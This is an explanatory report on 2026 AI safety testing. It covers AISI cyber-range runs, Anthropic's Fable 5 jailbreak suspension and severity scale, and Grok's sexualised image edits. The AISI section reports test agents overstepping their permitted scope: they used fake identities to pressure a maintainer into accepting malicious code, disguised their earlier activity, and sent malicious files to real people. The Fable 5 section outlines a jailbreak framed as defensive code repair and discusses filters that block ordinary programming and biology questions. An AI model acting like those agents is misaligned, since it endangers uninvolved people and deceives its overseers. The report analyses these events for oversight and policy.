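In July 2026, testing by the AI Security Institute (AISI) put outsiders at risk. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into to find a hidden piece of data. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

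Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, overstepping in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents used them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

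The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had narrowly prevented it.

The unsanctioned behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of noticing a suspicious data transfer on 28 July. The incident report calls this a "controlled evaluation". The term fairly describes how AISI protected its own systems, which no agent tried to attack, but the controls did not protect strangers on the internet.

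OpenAI (2026) explains that the agents' instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not cover how they could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. These problems can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in some runs where they had the information they needed.

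AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. AISI said it would require a justification for internet access, restrict connections more tightly, add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and check that the intended solution works. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Irregular, a private security company, had a similar accident while testing models. OpenAI disclosed that the tests were meant to be offline, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

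Testing models without safeguards is still useful for judging the most serious risks. Also giving the models unrestricted internet access is much harder to justify, because it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. AISI says it already used finer-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

### When access depends on permission

AISI soon failed to get early access to a model it wanted to test. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that AISI had not received the model before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. In April, AISI had been the only government organisation outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

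Anthropic only partly explained why it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, it declined to comment to the Financial Times, but had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI wrote in a September letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds that Anthropic restricted the model because people could misuse its abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

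That explains why Anthropic didn't sell the model to everyone, but not why it withheld it from AISI, which had tested Mythos 5 under similar restrictions. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to withhold the model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that Washington had made this request, though Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed it.

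Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available. AISI could presumably test Fable 5.1 as a customer, but it would face all the public safeguards, and its findings would come too late for Anthropic to change them before launch.

The dispute then spread to OpenAI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. Either US authorities had already reviewed Astra by then, or they had not applied the policy consistently.

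In October the Trump administration withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say whether AISI had Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

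The EU imposes legal duties on developers, but Britain was relying on voluntary agreements and had to lobby for access. That dependence could also influence what the AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes. It named GPT-5.5 when it reported the six-hour jailbreak, but its 2025 report leaves out the names of the models it timed. AISI says it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers, and that naming a weak model could help attackers find it. But needing companies' permission also gives AISI a reason not to embarrass them. Customers can't use anonymous results to choose a safer product.

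## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak, a suspension and a new filter

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to act on a reported flaw, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to do. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on the model because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that stops the reported technique but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. People still disagree about whether the jailbreak was dangerous, partly because neither the original report nor the results of the government's own tests appear to be public.

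### A launch behind wide filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected companies look for flaws in important software before criminals find them. It released Fable 5 to the public with safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

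When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic reported at launch that this "fallback" happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A biologist would have encountered it far more often, because the system sent most biology questions to Opus 4.8.

In testing before launch, an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent harmful cyber requests in single messages, with and without 30 published jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, Anthropic wrote that AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports, citing Anthropic's model card, that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and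 extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The bounty's 1,000 hours are therefore a poor guide to how long the best attackers would need.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

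Anthropic blocks requests that look clearly dangerous and also some that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. Without this margin, an attacker could get past the classifier by making a dangerous request look slightly less dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose that a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 1, that harmful requests score 0.8 or more, and that a good disguise lowers the score by 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) A filter that blocks requests scoring 0.8 or more would miss a harmful request whose disguise lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.6. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch that request, but it would also block every honest request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8, such as a developer asking whether some code is secure.

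Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by what they unblock:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which is very unlikely to do harm.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of dangerous requests.

Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

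The wider a developer's safety margin, the more harmless requests it blocks, and the more "jailbreaks" testers will find that produce nothing dangerous. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that someone has jailbroken Fable 5 unless they know what the model then produced.

Outside counts have the same limitation. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, found that 130 jailbreaks from its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is probably too low. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests, and had a panel of three models check each apparent success. He concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". His results are a good reason to doubt any claim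 of perfect safety, but they don't show how much an attacker would have gained.

### From Amazon's report to the suspension

In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to get security help from Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

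At least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon has confirmed very little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

On Friday 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States can count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

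The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for publicly available AI systems.

### What the two sides dispute

Officials gave the press differing descriptions of the jailbreak. Sources told Axios that it unlocked "portions" of Mythos, while Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that it unlocked the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a far milder account, describing a demonstration that found a small number of minor flaws, all already known.

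The best independent evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. They described their requests as defensive work, had the model repair the code, and then produced scripts to test the repairs through several manual steps. She thought this was exactly what a model should do for defenders.

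Anthropic had chosen Moussouris and given her the paper, which is a reason for some caution, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The paper may not be the government's only evidence. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but gave no results (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be mostly true. Anthropic did argue that the finding was minor, but it also could not have repaired the filter within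 the 90-minute deadline. The company estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, so it had little choice except to withdraw the model.

*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites people close to the matter as saying that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports officials' complaints that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. If the agencies did approve the launch, they either missed Amazon's technique in their tests or considered it acceptable, and the department changed its mind within days.

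The jailbreak may also have been more the trigger for the order than the underlying reason. The administration had already quarrelled with Anthropic over military use of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

### Could weaker models do the same work?

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing that other models couldn't do. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

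Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good".

An earlier test by a security vendor partly supports them. In April, Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) described trying GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws that the first Mythos model had found and that developers had since fixed. Vidoc concluded that the main building blocks were already public but still hard to use reliably.

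Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how many false leads it produced, so its comparison doesn't show how reliable the models are. A model that finds a flaw every time is much more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in 50 tries, even though both can find it. Some of the flaws were also public knowledge, so the models may have learned about them in training.

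A more serious gap is that the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic calls relatively simple. An attacker could use the same technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, and the weaker models' success on easy flaws would then be irrelevant. Anthropic doesn't report testing the technique on harder code. Its claim is therefore convincing about what Fable 5 produced for Amazon, but leaves open what the technique could have produced for someone else.

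The demonstration code also doesn't fit well in the "minor" category. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign uses. It classed finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, a group that overlaps with the safety margin. But it classed developing exploits as high-risk, a group it wants to block because only the user's identity and authorisation separate honest work from crime. By that list, the demonstration looks more like a narrow jailbreak with a harmless result than a minor jailbreak.

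### The new classifier and its cost

By Sunday 14 June, senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington. A US official told Axios that the engineers wanted to prove they had already solved the problem, but that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA didn't think the changes were good enough, and Anthropic had to make more changes. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

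The government attached conditions. In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised government testers more early access to models and their safeguards.

To address the jailbreak, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no rate for variants of the technique, which an attacker would try next.

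Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's description of CAISI's view is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected the first changes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general and still wanted this gap closed.

The new filter sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. So for the examples in Amazon's report, the filter may have changed which model responded more than whether a user could get the result. It provides real protection only on harder code, where Opus 4.8 would fail and Fable 5 might succeed, and Anthropic's comparison did not test such code.

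Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Users had already complained at launch that the filters were too strict, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Moussouris had warned, in a post quoted by Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, since repairing faulty code is a large part of ordinary programming.

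Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme through which researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. A faster channel would probably not have prevented the suspension, because Amazon had already told Anthropic directly. Anthropic and the government lacked an agreed way to decide how serious the finding was.

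### Rating a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic published an early draft of such a method, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, soon after Fable 5 returned. It is developing the scale with Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
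| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

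If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 ("Informational"). Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which can be CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Anthropic can raise the resulting score but can't lower it. It might raise the score if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. This rule stops a developer from arguing down an embarrassing score, although the developer still chooses the four scores used to calculate it.

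According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4, for example, to a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks. It gives CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a database attack that many tutorials cover.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the gain is zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw. The jailbreak is then rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

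Amazon's finding would also be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were conclusive, even though the technique needed little skill with language models and soon became public. If the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find, the capability gain would be above zero, and the scores for ease and discoverability would raise the total. Anthropic and the government therefore disagree mostly about the first axis, capability gain.

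That gives a lot of power to whoever measures it. A developer knows its own model best but also loses the most from a high rating. A few days before Anthropic published the draft, CNAS recommended that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it themselves. The government was in a dispute with Anthropic, so it would not be a neutral judge either. But a published procedure would give both sides less discretion.

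Another problem is that the baseline rises as the industry's models improve. If five companies sell models that can all find the same dangerous flaw, each can point to the other four and rate a jailbreak of its own model CJS-0, although attackers now have five places to get help. This is a sensible way to decide whether to recall one model, because recalling it would achieve little, but a bad way to judge the danger from all five.

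CNAS's four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three roughly match Anthropic's, but Anthropic's scale has no direct equivalent of depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange, throughout a conversation, or over a long task in which the model acts by itself. The omission is significant because the special danger of Mythos is its ability to chain several flaws into a complete attack.

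In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

### Loosening the filters

The wide filters caused problems for independent testers even before the suspension. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so the score measured Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

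Testers can at least account for a fallback when the system notifies them of it. Anthropic had also placed hidden limits on AI development work, and made them visible after researchers objected.

The biology filter changed most. Anthropic had chosen to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains how staff narrowed the filter. They rewrote its constitution, the written rules on which its training examples are based, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, they produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

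In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so far fewer questions went to a weaker model. It mainly helps doctors, nurses and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model (Claude Opus 5 by August), so professional biologists can't use Fable 5 for much of their research.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how often it misses such requests. The 85% figure measures only how much less the filter interferes, so readers can't tell from it whether the filter has become easier to get past.

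Anthropic loosened the cyber filter with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* gives the company's figure as a 60% reduction in false positives, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. The difference matters because fewer false positives means fewer harmless requests wrongly flagged, while a filter can also intervene less often by letting more dangerous requests through. Axios also lists an 85% drop for biology, which is probably the August change counted again.

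Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many false positives the July classifier added, so it's unclear how much Fable 5.1 improves on the original launch. If the classifier doubled the number of false positives and the 60% cut is measured from that doubled level, programmers would still face 80% as many as they did on 9 June.

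## Grok's image editing: outside tests after harm had begun

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a one-click way to alter photos with Grok. People quickly used it to publicly create fake images of women and children undressed.

A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok's account to put the person in a bikini. The account then posted the altered picture publicly, where the person in it could see it. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

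### What xAI had disclosed

xAI does not appear to have published results from any test of the editing feature, before its launch or since. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has filed three annual reports. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

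Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is a very small team for a product with tens of millions of users, but it could still have tried the most obvious requests.

The company also had earlier warnings. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public replies on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). When the scandal broke the following January, a European Commission spokesman told reporters it was "not the first time" Grok had produced such output, according to Fortune (2026).

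In early January, Grok's account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot writes that account's replies, so the post is poor evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

### Estimating the total from a sample

Because Grok's account replied in public, researchers could study its output without xAI's help. In work closer to monitoring than to red teaming, they collected posts, had other AI models label the images, and checked some of the labels by eye.

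The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The campaign group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The group then scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.62 million images that Grok had posted:

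12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.65 and n = 20,000, the 95% margin of error is 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images either way. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on only 101 images. Its 95% range is about 18,800 to 27,900.

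Labelling mistakes could add roughly ten times as much uncertainty as sampling error. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that the Center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. This score combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of sexualised images that it flags. If the model flagged every sexualised image, about 9.5% of its flags were wrong, and the true total would be 2.7 million. If every flag was correct, the model missed about 9.5% of the sexualised images, and the total would be 3.3 million.

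The Center's staff checked by hand every image the model had labelled as showing a child. This removed false alarms but could not recover images the model had missed, so labelling mistakes probably made the figure for children too low.

The Center's definition of "sexualised" included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center didn't examine the prompts or the original photos. The Center therefore could not tell how many images were edits of real photos, or how many of the people shown had consented, so the three million figure is not a count of victims.

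Some indirect evidence suggests that consent was rare. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. In 97.5% of the replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post, though that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

Vergnolle overstates the finding by writing that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the Center was counting sexualised images of children. It took steps to avoid viewing abuse material, which the law restricts even for researchers.

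### Why other counts differ

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The detection company Copyleaks found only about one nonconsensual image a minute, as Indicator reports.

| Count | Period | What it covered | Result |
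|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
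| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About one a minute |

The two largest estimates are closer than they seem, because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, and The Independent gives the Center's figure for women as almost two million. Conger's team also worked from a much larger set than the Center's, with 525,000 images that two AI models labelled and people partly checked.

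Oh's count probably missed many images. According to TechSpot (2026), she calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies a total of about 7,900 images an hour. Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million images, or about 20,000 an hour. The day she chose may have been quieter than average, but it would have had to be far quieter to explain the whole gap. Copyleaks must have watched a small part of the output or used a much narrower definition.

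Bouchaud found that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes fully clothed people. A manual check of those images found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample, compared with the Center's 0.5%. Bouchaud's collection ended on 1 January, a week before the Center's, so the share may have changed in between.

None of these studies could count images that people made privately. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse imagery, said people had also used Grok's separate app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

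X has also made outside research harder. Marsh, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the group's research into AI-made sexual images. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

### The restrictions and the retests

| Date in 2026 | Change | What still got through |
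|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users | Paying users could still undress people, and Grok's website did it for free |
| 14 January | X blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing worldwide, and newly generated images of this kind where they are illegal | Grok's account still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app and website still made sexual images |
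| January, exact date not given | xAI blocked revealing images of real people on the separate Grok service | Journalists and researchers reported further sexualised images later in January and in June |
| Announced 14 October | The company, by then called SpaceXAI, blocked pornographic images on the separate Grok service for UK users, along with sexually explicit chats with its companion characters | Unknown |

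Journalists found gaps after each of the January changes. Futurism (2026) cites a Wired report that Grok's website still produced graphic images for free after X put the feature behind a paywall. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes how the two rules of 14 January differed in geographic reach. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but not for other tight clothing.

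Reuters ran the most systematic retest, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and said the person pictured had not consented. Using their own photos let them test for the abuse without harming a stranger.

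Between 14 and 16 January, Reuters reporters gave Grok 55 prompts, and it produced sexualised images for 45 of them (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. Reuters does not say how many of the other 10 prompts contained the same warnings, so readers can't tell whether the warnings had any effect.

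Reuters asked xAI for comment, then tried another 43 prompts on 27 and 28 January. Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of them (67%). This is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap at least this large between the two rounds would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed and the prompts were equally difficult. Of the 24 prompts that failed across both rounds, only seven produced a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave a generic error, did not respond or drew somebody else, so some of the failures may have been glitches.

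The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions or say whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies". X had earlier told the press that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That policy applies after an image has been made, and it does not cover images that are degrading but legal.

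In June, *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research showing that users could still make fake nudes with Grok. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. The second finding is weaker evidence about the current filters, because pictures from January could still have been online in June.

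### Why a rule failed outside X

People can use Grok through its X account, its own app and its website. If a developer trains a model to refuse a request, the refusal should carry over to every product that uses the model, but adding a filter or instruction to one product is much quicker than retraining. The January results suggest that xAI added a filter or instruction rather than retraining the model, because Grok's X account stopped producing most bikini images while the app and website continued to produce them.

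The move away from public posts also made the problem harder to measure. Researchers saw fewer images on X after 14 January but could not tell how many people had switched to the app. Outsiders then had to test prompts themselves, as Reuters did. Such tests can show whether abuse is possible, but not how common it is.

The October restriction on pornographic images applies to people with UK internet addresses, so it does not protect a woman in Britain if someone in another country uploads her photo.

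British law had a similar gap. Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Ofcom says that xAI nevertheless restricted that service in January after talks with the regulator. Reuters' results from 27 and 28 January mean that the restriction had not yet started, did not apply everywhere or did not work reliably. Ofcom's October announcement included no test results for the old restriction or the new ones.

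### Investigations still open in late 2026

Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must send the company a provisional decision and consider the reply before making a final one. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could sometimes view pornography on X, and X changed its system in response.

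The European Commission announced an investigation on 26 January and had not finished it by early December. By then it had fined only two companies under the Digital Services Act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, but that fine came in December 2025, so it could not have concerned the January images.

An EU ban on AI systems that generate nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has not vigorously enforced the old ones. Her objection is reasonable for images on X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. But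 the new ban applies to AI systems, so it should also cover Grok's app and website.

### What earlier testing could have changed

If Grok complied with 82% of such requests before launch, the rate Reuters found in its first round of tests, three independent prompts would have exposed the problem more than 99% of the time. xAI could have found it without experts or a new kind of jailbreak. Its usage policy already banned sexualised images of children, so testers would have had a clear rule to check against.

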